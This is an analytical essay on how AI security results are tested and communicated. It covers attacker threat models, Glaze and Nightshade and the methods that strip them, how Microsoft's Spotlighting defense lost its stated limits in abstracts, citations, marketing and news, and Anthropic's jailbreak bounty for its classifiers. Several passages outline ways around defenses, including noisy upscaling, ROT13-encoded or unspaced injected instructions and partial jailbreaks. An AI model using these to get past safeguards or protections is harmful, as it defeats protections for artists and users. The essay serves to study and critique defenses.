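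Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used the fewest, but it had two people and finished on day 42. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team automated its queries and probably put in little effort. The winners waited to see how their rivals did, so the dates exaggerate their effort, but a criminal would probably still prefer one of the other methods.

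Attackers also face defenses other than the model. On Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity before a model judges the content of a post. A spammer who fails usually can't tell which check was responsible. Few researchers study systems like this. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on a real system, and 63% used images.

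### What attackers can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders can see and change. Only 4.1% worked on a system where outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% worked on one that let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private.

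In the survey, Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries a system allows, and they compared the answers with the number of queries that eleven published black-box attacks need.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | |
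| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Few systems set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. The 4.8% figure overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with higher limits. Counting those systems, the attack would fit about 24% of the total.

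Research on poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, shows a similar gap. Of 16 papers in an earlier survey, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data. Grosse and colleagues found that fewer than 11% of their respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, but that all six attacks they considered were possible against some respondents' systems.

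Some of the figures probably understate the danger. Nearly half of respondents fine-tune a model that someone else made. If that model is public, an attacker who guesses which one can build an attack on the original and try it on the product. Respondents could also report only the kinds of access they knew about. The survey counts an internal factory tool the same as a chatbot with millions of users, and it dates from 2023.

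Eykholt and colleagues give an extreme example of a threat model that assumes a powerful attacker. In a paper from a leading security conference, a hospital employee wants to open a patient's record without alerting a model that detects suspicious access. The attacker has the model's weights. Even in a version where the attacker's knowledge is incomplete, they know of about 24,700 of one week's access requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Someone with that much access would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the model.

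A threat model can give the attacker too much knowledge and too few options. The usual white-box attacker has the model's weights, which few outsiders can get, but isn't allowed to crop a logo, which anyone can do. The extra knowledge only makes the test harder, so at worst a company pays for more protection than it needs. But a defense that passes this harder test may still fail when real attackers do something the threat model left out.

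### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most applications may have no immediate need for a robust model. Their 2023 preprint explains why with a simple calculation. Suppose a normal model has accuracy *A*, a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A robust model loses *z* in accuracy but gets no more attacked inputs wrong than ordinary ones. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

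(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *z*

which simplifies to *z* = *pA*. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. That leaves out the cost of training it.

Real robust models are much worse than this. Jung and Szyller's model is about 81% accurate on ordinary photographs and 51% on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors than the 95% model only if more than about 21% of inputs are attacks. That threshold falls to about 2.6% if a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, and to about 0.3% if it does a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference in damage can be large. A bank may recover a loan that it approved by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has moved abroad.

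They recommend cheaper precautions first. A company can require a credit card to sign up, retrain its model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and check a random sample of decisions by hand. These checks also help the company estimate *p*.

A robust model makes more sense when attackers can get a copy of the product. The antivirus company Cylance used a list of safe features to avoid false alarms. Researchers extracted the list from the product and inserted text from it into malicious files, which the product then accepted. Cylance couldn't keep its software away from attackers because it had to give the software to customers. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies.

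The probabilities in their analysis are their own judgements, and at least one is out of date. They doubted that anyone would copy a model by querying it, because building a new one seemed just as easy. AI companies now worry about this kind of copying, as the research on distillation defenses shows.

### What Glaze and Nightshade promised

Visual artists already face forgers who download about 20 pictures by one artist and fine-tune an image generator on them. The fine-tuning takes less than 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, and the generator can then produce new pictures in the artist's style. Forgers have shared such models online for anyone to use.

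*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool that artists run on their pictures before posting them. An image generator has a component that turns a picture into numbers describing its features. Glaze searches for faint changes that move those numbers towards another style, so that a realistic portrait might register as an abstract painting. A generator trained on several such pictures learns the wrong style. The small perturbation budget is realistic here because the defender makes the change, and artists don't want to spoil their work.

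Shan and colleagues claimed that Glaze disrupted mimicry more than 92% of the time in normal conditions and more than 85% against countermeasures. Artists judged many of the results, and 1,156 took part in the main survey. The paper assumed that the forger, possibly a large company, had a public image generator, the artist's pictures and a lot of computing power. Someone who cleans the pictures before training on them is therefore within the threat model.

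Nightshade goes further and tries to damage the generator itself. According to the University of Cambridge, a model trained on the altered pictures learns to associate the artist's style with unrelated concepts. By June 2025, the two tools had been downloaded almost nine million times, though one person may have downloaded several versions.

### How forgers can remove the protection

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Their most effective method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then enlarges it with a program that has learned to remove noise. The program also removes much of the protection. Both steps used software that already existed when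 the protection tools came out.

For each artist, the team made pictures from ten text prompts, using one generator trained on cleaned pictures and another trained on unprotected originals. Five online workers compared each pair for quality, and workers in a separate study compared them for style. People would prefer the picture from the cleaned set 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With noisy upscaling, the figure for the median artist was above 40% for each tool, so little protection was left.

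Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues calculated that Glaze's published results implied at most 10% on their scale, but they got 30% by using a standard training script instead of the Glaze team's. A forger chooses the script, so a protection that depends on which one is used fails within its own threat model.

When the team tried four methods and chose the best picture for each prompt, the cleaned set beat the unprotected one. But the unprotected set had only one attempt per prompt, so the comparison favoured the forger. The results also varied widely between artists, and ten artists is a small sample.

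The judges were not artists, whereas Shan and colleagues had relied on artists' opinions. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists too, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that lay opinion still matters because art buyers are often lay people.

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They said the upscaling also destroys detail in the artwork, especially in faces and textured pictures, and they released version 2.1 with stronger protection against it.

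*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that anyone can run Glaze or Nightshade. An attacker can therefore make any number of protected pictures and compare them with the originals. LightShed learns from these examples what the added pattern looks like, then finds and removes it in other pictures. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones.

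The 99.98% is LightShed's detection rate, not the share of pictures it restored. The abstract states that the method also removes the protection effectively, but gives no comparable figure for removal. Detection alone could even suit some artists, because a company that discarded every marked picture would be doing what they had asked for.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general image models can now defeat this kind of protection, so forgers may soon not need a specialised tool. The paper predicts that the threat will grow as the models improve.

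### Why an artist cannot protect an old picture again

Suppose an artist posted a picture in 2023 treated with the first version of Glaze, and a forger saved a copy. When version 2.1 came out, the artist could replace the picture on their own website, but not the forger's copy or any copy in an internet archive. The forger can wait for a better method of removing Glaze and apply it to the old file.

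Hönig and colleagues regard this as a basic disadvantage for anyone who has to act first. A new version of Glaze can protect new pictures, but attackers can still train on older ones with weak protection or none. Shan and colleagues had reported that 87.2% of artists still rated the protection successful when three-quarters of an artist's pictures were unprotected. If that figure held, an artist with many old pictures online could still benefit. But the figure comes from the original evaluation, which did not include noisy upscaling.

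### Whether imperfect protection helps or harms

Hönig and colleagues warn that these tools create a "false sense of security". Artists who trust them may publish work they would otherwise have kept private, and end up worse off than if they had no tool. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security '25* (2025) also refers to "a false sense of protection".

The Glaze team reply that security is a continuing struggle, and that people are right to use virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters even though all of them sometimes fail. Forgers harm artists every day, so a tool that works for a while does some good. They also write that most or all artists "understand this is an ongoing battle" and will update their tools and treat their pictures again.

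The team's reply overstates the critics' position by summarizing the paper's message as "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". Hönig and colleagues say that insecure tools may be worse than none, and they call for other kinds of protection and for very high confidence in any widely publicized tool.

A spam filter that catches most spam is useful even though some gets through, and Glaze may similarly put off forgers who won't bother with an extra step. But unlike an email provider, which can update its filter before the next message arrives, an artist can't update a picture that a forger already has. Deterring most forgers may also achieve little if another succeeds and shares the resulting model.

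Two facts about users would most help settle the dispute. The first is whether the tools lead artists to publish more. Shan and colleagues found that 53% of the artists who post online had already reduced or removed their work because of AI, or expected to. More than half of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers. If Glaze persuades them to keep posting, it helps them find customers but also exposes more of their work.

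A forger needs only about 20 pictures, so an artist who already has hundreds of unprotected works online risks little more by posting new ones. An artist who would otherwise have published almost nothing could lose much more by trusting a tool that fails.

The dispute also depends on how many artists overestimate the protection. The critics' argument holds only if a substantial number do, and the Glaze team's reply holds only if few do. The team offer no survey to support their view, and Hönig and colleagues write only that artists "may believe" the tools are effective. It would also help to know how many forgers try to remove the protection and how many give up.

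Nobody appears to have measured any of this. The closest work is *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which surveyed about 200 artists, two-thirds of them professionals, on their concerns about AI art and what they had done in response. A similar survey could ask Glaze users how often they expect it to fail and which pictures they would take down if they learned that a forger could remove the protection with free software.

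## How the limits drop out in abstracts, citations, products and news

An artist can install Glaze, or a company can turn on a defense against prompt injection, without seeing the paper that tested it. They learn about the tool from shorter texts, such as an abstract, a product page, a news story or a chatbot's summary. These texts have to leave something out, and the limits are the easiest thing to cut.

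Limits drop out partly because a sentence is still grammatical without them. "Fewer than 2% of keyword attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 when it answered questions about a document" can shrink to "fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded", which is a much stronger claim. Similarly, removing "in *A*" from "every attacker in *A* fails" turns a claim about some attackers into a claim about all of them. But if some attacker in *A* succeeds, then some attacker succeeds, so an attack result shortened this way is still true. Careless shortening therefore tends to exaggerate defenses more than attacks.

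The history of Spotlighting, a Microsoft defense against prompt injection, illustrates most of these steps. Microsoft's researchers wrote the paper, and the company sells the product and has described it on many web pages. One example can't show how often limits are dropped, but researchers in medicine and psychology have measured similar losses on a larger scale.

### What the Spotlighting paper tested

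*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to help a model tell untrusted text from its instructions. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so that "please send the file" becomes "please^send^the^file". Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read. In each case the developer also tells the model not to obey anything in the untrusted text.

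The team generated 1,000 documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. Three OpenAI models then summarised the documents or answered questions about them. An attack counted as a success only if the model's whole reply was the keyword. A normal summary that mentioned the keyword in passing counted as a failed attack.

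The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo varied widely with the method:

| Method | Attack success, summaries | Attack success, questions | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | About 50% to 60% | Not stated | |
| Delimiting | About half the undefended rate | Not stated | Not stated |
| Datamarking | 3.1% | 8.0% | No loss on four benchmarks |
| Encoding | 0.0% | 1.8% | Large loss |

Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models, such as GPT-4, which handled encoded text well. They advised against delimiting because an attacker who learned the marker could copy it. They also identified ways an attacker might get around simple versions of the other two methods, datamarking and encoding. An attack written without spaces would contain no datamarks. If the defense used ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places, an attacker could write the malicious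 instruction in ROT13 and the defense would turn it into plain English.

The paper proposed random markers and base64 as remedies, and said that defenders must assume an attacker has seen the whole system prompt. But its experiment was a static test with no such attacker, so its reasoning covers a much stronger attacker than its results do.

Showing the model a few examples of attacks cut the attack success rate to below 5%, but the team had little confidence in that figure because the examples resembled the attacks in the test. The team expected better generalization from Spotlighting, which addresses the underlying confusion between instructions and data. That prediction is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

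### How the abstract combines the best results

The abstract reports that the attack success rate fell from over 50% to "below 2% in our experiments", while the models did their ordinary tasks almost as well as before. It limits the result to the experiments and to "GPT-family models", but leaves out the keyword attack, the artificial documents and the choice of method.

That last omission matters most. Each half of the abstract's sentence is true of some combination of model and method, but a reader will naturally assume that both halves describe the same one. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, only encoding brought attack success rates below 2% on both tasks, and it badly damaged the model's ordinary work. Datamarking did not cause this damage but left success rates of 3.1% and 8.0%. GPT-4 could handle encoding, but it tended to have the lowest attack success rates to begin with.

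The abstract also calls Spotlighting "a robust defense" without specifying the attacks. Linguists call this kind of sentence a generic, a general statement about a kind of thing without "all", "most" or a number. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, found at least one generic in 89% of 1,149 psychology articles. They also found that readers consider a result more important and more widely applicable when it is stated as a generic than when it is stated in the past tense.

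Generics are convenient because they allow exceptions. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* gives the example "boys play with trucks", which stays true even if some boys don't. According to *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025), people accept such statements on very little evidence. Yet students in other experiments took them to cover almost every member of the group. An author can therefore support a generic with little evidence and still have readers take it as nearly universal, which is a particular problem in security because attackers look for the exceptions.

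The 89% counts every article with at least one generic, and many generics are justified, so it doesn't measure exaggeration. It also describes psychology articles, and security abstracts are more likely to include a success rate. A figure such as "below 2%" looks more precise than a generic, but it has the same weakness if the reader doesn't know which attacks it covers.

*Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found generics in 76.6% of the texts it sampled from the *Lancet* but in only 11.8% of those from *JAMA*. Editorial habits may explain part of that gap, so authors could probably use fewer generics. But switching to the past tense may not be enough, because in *Generics in science communication*, lay readers judged even past-tense conclusions to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did.

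### What a title implies

In lectures in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people convey more than their words literally mean. If a teacher tells you "I've marked some of the essays", you conclude that some are still unmarked, although the sentence would also be true if the teacher had marked them all. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. Listeners draw it because they assume that speakers give as much relevant information as their listeners need.

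A title that begins "Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks" can lead readers to conclude that the defense works against these attacks in general. The wording doesn't literally guarantee success, since a defense can fail. But readers choosing a defense would want to know if it had been tested against only one simple attack, and they draw the broader conclusion because the title contains no such warning.

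A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "I've marked some of the essays, in fact all of them". Hines and colleagues cancel their title's implicature when they describe the keyword attack, but someone who reads only the title won't see that description. The CaMeL paper's title uses "Defeating", which is harder to take back. Defeating something means succeeding, so later admitting that the problem remains contradicts the title.

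A title that leaves out the threat model might lead a manager comparing products to read the defense as a guarantee. Other researchers in the field probably won't, because they don't expect a title to include the threat model. A title can signal limits without getting longer. "Reducing Simple Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" has the same number of words as the original title, "Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting".

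### How citations turn a result into a fact

A later paper may summarize an earlier one in a single sentence, and other researchers may then copy that sentence without reading the original. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this process for the belief that muscle fibres in patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis produce the protein β amyloid and are damaged by it. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the belief and mapped 675 citations between them.

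Ten of the papers reported experiments relevant to the belief. The four that supported it all came from one laboratory and received 94% of the citations to these ten papers. The other six weakened or contradicted it and received 6%. Two of those six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, so authors seem to have avoided citing unfavorable findings regardless of who produced them.

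Some papers changed the meaning of work they cited. One study had found no sign of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients, and the precursor or protein in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as support, and one of them described the finding as "confirmed". In another case, a suggestion that deposits "may represent early changes" became a statement that they come first. Of 37 citations for this claim about timing, nine were to papers that did not address it.

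Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the belief, but this number exaggerates the effect because chains multiply as a network grows. The count of 636 supportive citations against 21 critical ones is easier to interpret. Greenberg examined only one belief, but other papers have since found similar patterns, including *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, on a form of lung surgery, and *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, on figures for farming and water. Researchers chose these cases because they looked interesting, so the cases show that the problem occurs in several fields but not how common it is.

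Authors in AI security may be less likely to ignore contrary evidence, because a successful attack on a well-known defense attracts attention. They probably still change the meaning of the claims they cite, since a one-sentence citation leaves little room for limits in any field. To measure this, researchers would need to build a citation network like Greenberg's around a defense that later failed, and classify every citation after the break by what its author wrote.

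Descriptions of Spotlighting can vary widely between papers that cite it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) devotes a section to it. Google's version inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The paper explains that this works mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an attack, and warns that it would probably work less well against attacks in some languages.

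In a paper covering twelve defenses, Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting in one sentence, as placing special delimiters around trusted text. In the original paper, Hines and colleagues put the markers on the untrusted text. They advised against delimiting and recommended two other versions, datamarking and encoding, which that sentence leaves out.

The limits of a benchmark can disappear in the same way. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, acknowledged that the attacks in its 629 security cases were "relatively simple". *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that its defense reduced attack success on this benchmark from 54.53% to 0.00%, and calls the result "perfect defense". Even if the test used all 629 cases, a result of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.5% for attacks of the same kind, and it is no evidence about more sophisticated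 attacks.

### How Microsoft described its own defense

Microsoft has described Spotlighting to customers, engineers and general readers. The launch post, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024), presented Spotlighting alongside Prompt Shields, a filter trained to recognise attacks. Zarfati also co-wrote the Spotlighting paper. Later that year, Microsoft published a feature for general readers, *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* (Ho, 2024).

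In May 2025 Microsoft added Spotlighting to Prompt Shields as an option, and Adesida (2025) announced it to developers in *Enterprise-grade controls for AI apps and agents built with Azure AI Foundry*. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* is written for "IT decision makers". *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) and Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* are for people who design systems.

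| Page | What it promises | What remains of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Zarfati, launch post | To "reduce the risk" | It promises a reduction only |
| Ho, feature | It "can reduce attack risk" | Later quotes a manager on "closing off these attack vectors" |
| Adesida, announcement | To "detect and block" attacks "in real time" | The text under the heading has "helps prevent" |
| Microsoft, marketing page | "An unparalleled level of protection" from Prompt Shields and related features | Covers "many kinds" of attack |
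| Microsoft, security article | To help a model distinguish instructions from outside text | Such a defense may not stop every attack |
| Microsoft, design guidance | To "isolate and neutralize external content" | Designers should expect some attacks to succeed |

The boldest wording also misstates what Spotlighting does. In the paper, Spotlighting marks every document so that the model is less likely to obey instructions inside it. It doesn't detect or block attacks, as the filter in Prompt Shields does. After Microsoft offered the two together, it began to describe Spotlighting as detecting and blocking attacks too. Microsoft's documentation still describes only the marking, which Spotlighting does by converting documents to base64.

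That documentation lists higher processing costs, a risk of exceeding the document size limit, and a restriction to one programming interface under "Cost and limitations", none of which concerns attackers. The page also omits the paper's advice to use encoding only with highly capable models and to check its effect on each task. Zarfati's launch post calls delimiters "a natural starting point" without mentioning that the paper recommends against them.

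The figures also appear without their context. A Microsoft product announcement repeats the fall from over 50% to below 2% and mentions experiments with GPT models, but not the keyword attack. A Microsoft security post gives different numbers, from more than 20% to "below the threshold of detection". Just before these numbers, it describes an email that makes an assistant find password-reset messages and send them to an attacker. The published experiment tested nothing like this, but a reader would assume that the figures cover such attacks.

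"Below the threshold of detection" presumably means that no attack succeeded in the test. If the test had 1,000 documents, like the one in the paper, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 malicious emails could expect about three to work, even without improving the attack.

Microsoft's security staff clearly knew about these limits. In their article, they call Spotlighting a "probabilistic" defense, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out, and explain that the company designs its systems so that a successful injection does little harm. Microsoft's version of delimiting uses a random marker, which is harder for an attacker to copy. The company also organised a public contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), whose participants knew which defenses they faced. More than 800 people took part, producing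 a collection of over 370,000 prompts.

The difference seems to lie in the intended reader. Engineers need to know where Spotlighting fails so they can decide what other protection to build, but the same information makes it harder for a marketing page to persuade customers to switch it on. One reader of the launch post still asked whether the controls would recognise an instruction hidden in a document by a cipher based on Fibonacci numbers. None of the comments under the post answers the question.

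### Exaggeration that starts before the news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, checked whether the exaggeration that scientists often blame on journalists was already in the press releases. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and 668 related news stories. They looked for advice that went further than the paper's, correlations presented as causes, and animal results applied to people.

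| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, after an exaggerated release | News stories that had it, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But the differences are large, and journalists under time pressure often reuse the wording they are given. Sumner and colleagues used the original papers as their baseline, so they didn't count any exaggeration already in them.

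They also found little sign that exaggeration increased news coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure was 69% for releases that included a caveat about cause and effect and 51% for those without one, though few releases had such caveats. A press officer who leaves out a study's limits to win coverage may therefore gain nothing.

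The result about copied wording probably applies to AI security, where companies announce their own defenses and the trade press relies on those announcements. In the launch post, Zarfati wrote that Prompt Shields used "advanced machine learning algorithms and natural language processing" to identify and neutralize threats. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Azure AI unveils 'Prompt Shields' to combat LLM manipulation* repeated most of that sentence. It also described Spotlighting as "designed to thwart indirect attacks", although Zarfati had said only that it would reduce the risk.

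Reporters can also drop limits that a company has stated clearly. Microsoft's 2025 security article explains at length that some injections will get through. The first key takeaway in Cyber Security News' coverage of it, *Microsoft Details Defence Techniques Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, was that Microsoft uses its tools "to stop prompt injection in AI". Sumner and colleagues also found that between 10% and 18% of stories exaggerated even when the press release had not.

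The finding about coverage is less relevant to product pages, which are meant to sell. The study did not measure whether companies lose customers when they state limits honestly.

### When a chatbot writes the summary

Readers can now skip the news story and ask a chatbot to summarise the paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how well ten models preserve the scope of a finding. The four older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The other six were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

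The models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it was an unquantified generalization, used the present tense or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. When ChatGPT-4o was prompted to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80.

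LLaMA 3.3 70B and ChatGPT-4o broadened conclusions far more often than the older models did. Summaries by the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo weren't significantly broader than the originals. For full articles, the researchers also compared summaries by three of the models (GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) with summaries that medical experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries.

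Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, so their percentages may not describe the chatbots people use today. They also judged breadth by wording, so changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" counts as broadening the claim even if the evidence would justify the change.

This measure would miss much of what can go wrong when a security paper is summarized. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had a broad conclusion, which means 88 of the 100 from general science journals did. The Spotlighting abstract would probably count as broad too because it is in the present tense, so a chatbot could drop "in our experiments" from it without changing the score. A better test for security papers would check whether a summary still names the attacks and models and gives the number of attempts.

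Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse, but none of the three prompts in the study asked for the limits. Asking which attacks were tried in a paper may get a more useful answer than asking for a careful summary, and this would be easy to test.

### How "twelve defenses failed" becomes "AI defenses don't work"

The limits of attack papers can drop out too. The title of the paper by Nasr and colleagues says that stronger attacks "Bypass Defenses Against LLM Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections", without specifying how many defenses. The number, twelve, appears only in the abstract. Someone summarizing the study from its title could easily write "AI defenses don't work".

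"Skilled attackers beat these twelve defenses" can be shortened to "attackers beat some defenses" and still be true. But if "some" is also dropped, readers tend to take "attackers beat defenses" as a claim about nearly all attackers and nearly all defenses. One successful attacker refutes the claim that a defense stops every attacker, but doesn't show that other attackers would succeed.

In the body of their paper, Nasr and colleagues write that they did not aim "to provide a full evaluation of defenses across all attacks", and that the success rates for different defenses are not necessarily comparable. They mainly criticize how researchers test defenses. They mostly attacked the defenses one at a time, although they report that their attacks also got past several filters combined.

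Nasr and colleagues beat Spotlighting more than 95% of the time, but their description mentions only delimiters. If they tested only that version, they confirmed the original paper's warning about delimiting, and their figure doesn't apply to datamarking or encoding. Those two methods might well fail against the same attackers, but that would need to be tested.

The claim that "AI defenses don't work" is close to true of these twelve defenses against a determined expert, but it is poor advice for a company deciding whether to keep a cheap filter that catches the crudest attacks. Dropping the filter would let those attacks through, though relying on it alone would probably be the worse mistake if the model can read confidential email and send messages.

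## What "no universal jailbreak found" does and does not say

When telling customers and governments how well a filter on a powerful model works, Anthropic has often reported that people attacked the system for thousands of hours and none of them found a universal jailbreak. This claim is more careful than "secure" because it reports the result of a test. Its value depends on what would have counted as universal and on whether later attackers will be like the people who took part.

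### What counts as universal

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and produces detailed, specific harmful information. In the paper's main test, the domain was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The attacker they had in mind has no scientific training, wants to make such a weapon, needs help with many steps, and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. If this attacker gets a detailed answer to each step 60% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. An unreliable jailbreak is therefore of little use to this attacker, while a universal one in effect removes the safeguards.

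The defense adds two classifiers to the model. One checks each request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It invited 405 people, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They estimated these participants' total effort at 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, so the widely quoted "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of the range.

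An automatic grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. The result depends on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|
| All ten questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model | No report |
| More than six questions, with at least half the detail | Nine reports |
| As much detail as an unguarded model | At most five questions in one report, or six across all of one person's reports |

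Nobody found a universal jailbreak by the first standard, which Anthropic had set. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, restates the earlier definition as getting past the safeguards on "a majority of target queries". If half the detail is enough, nine reports in the first test meet that looser definition (second row).

Sharma and colleagues read high-scoring reports and found many answers that had earned points from the grader without giving an attacker usable help. If the grader was too generous, the absence of any report with ten out of ten is stronger evidence for the defense. But they accept that the grader could also be too strict.

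One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the software around the classifiers and left it out of the results. Leaving it out is fair in a claim about classifiers, but a user of the whole system would still have received the harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues later warned that such faults can amount to jailbreaks and that the whole system needs testing.

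### The prototype and the later version

The prototype that people attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it differently, according to its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
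| Attackers | 183 people | 10,000 machine-generated prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of prompts succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
| Effect on ordinary users | About 44% of traffic refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

The "3,000 hours" and "0.38%" figures come from different versions of the system, so a reader who combines them is describing a system that nobody tested. A careful reader can separate the two because the abstract calls one version "early" and the other "enhanced". But the title mentions only the thousands of hours, and the abstract concludes that a defense against universal jailbreaks can also be practical. The evidence for each half of that conclusion comes from a different version, much as with the two halves of the Spotlighting abstract.

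Anthropic wrote that the later version had "a similar level of robustness" and supported this with two static tests. In the first, about 440 of the 10,000 prompts got through. In the second, the team replayed a sample of prompts from the bounty against classifiers built with the improved method, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype. Sharma and colleagues note that nobody had specifically attacked the improved system, so the results may not be fully representative.

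The paper also states other limits. The participants were "a subset of potential adversaries". The reward required only half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger jailbreak. The test covered a chatbot answering questions fixed in advance, and the paper predicts that continued testing will turn up weaknesses.

### What the public demo found

On 3 February 2025, the day of the announcement, Anthropic opened a demo in which anyone could attack a guarded model. The demo's eight questions were about chemical weapons, which were also the subject of the later version, so the demo probably ran that version or something close to it.

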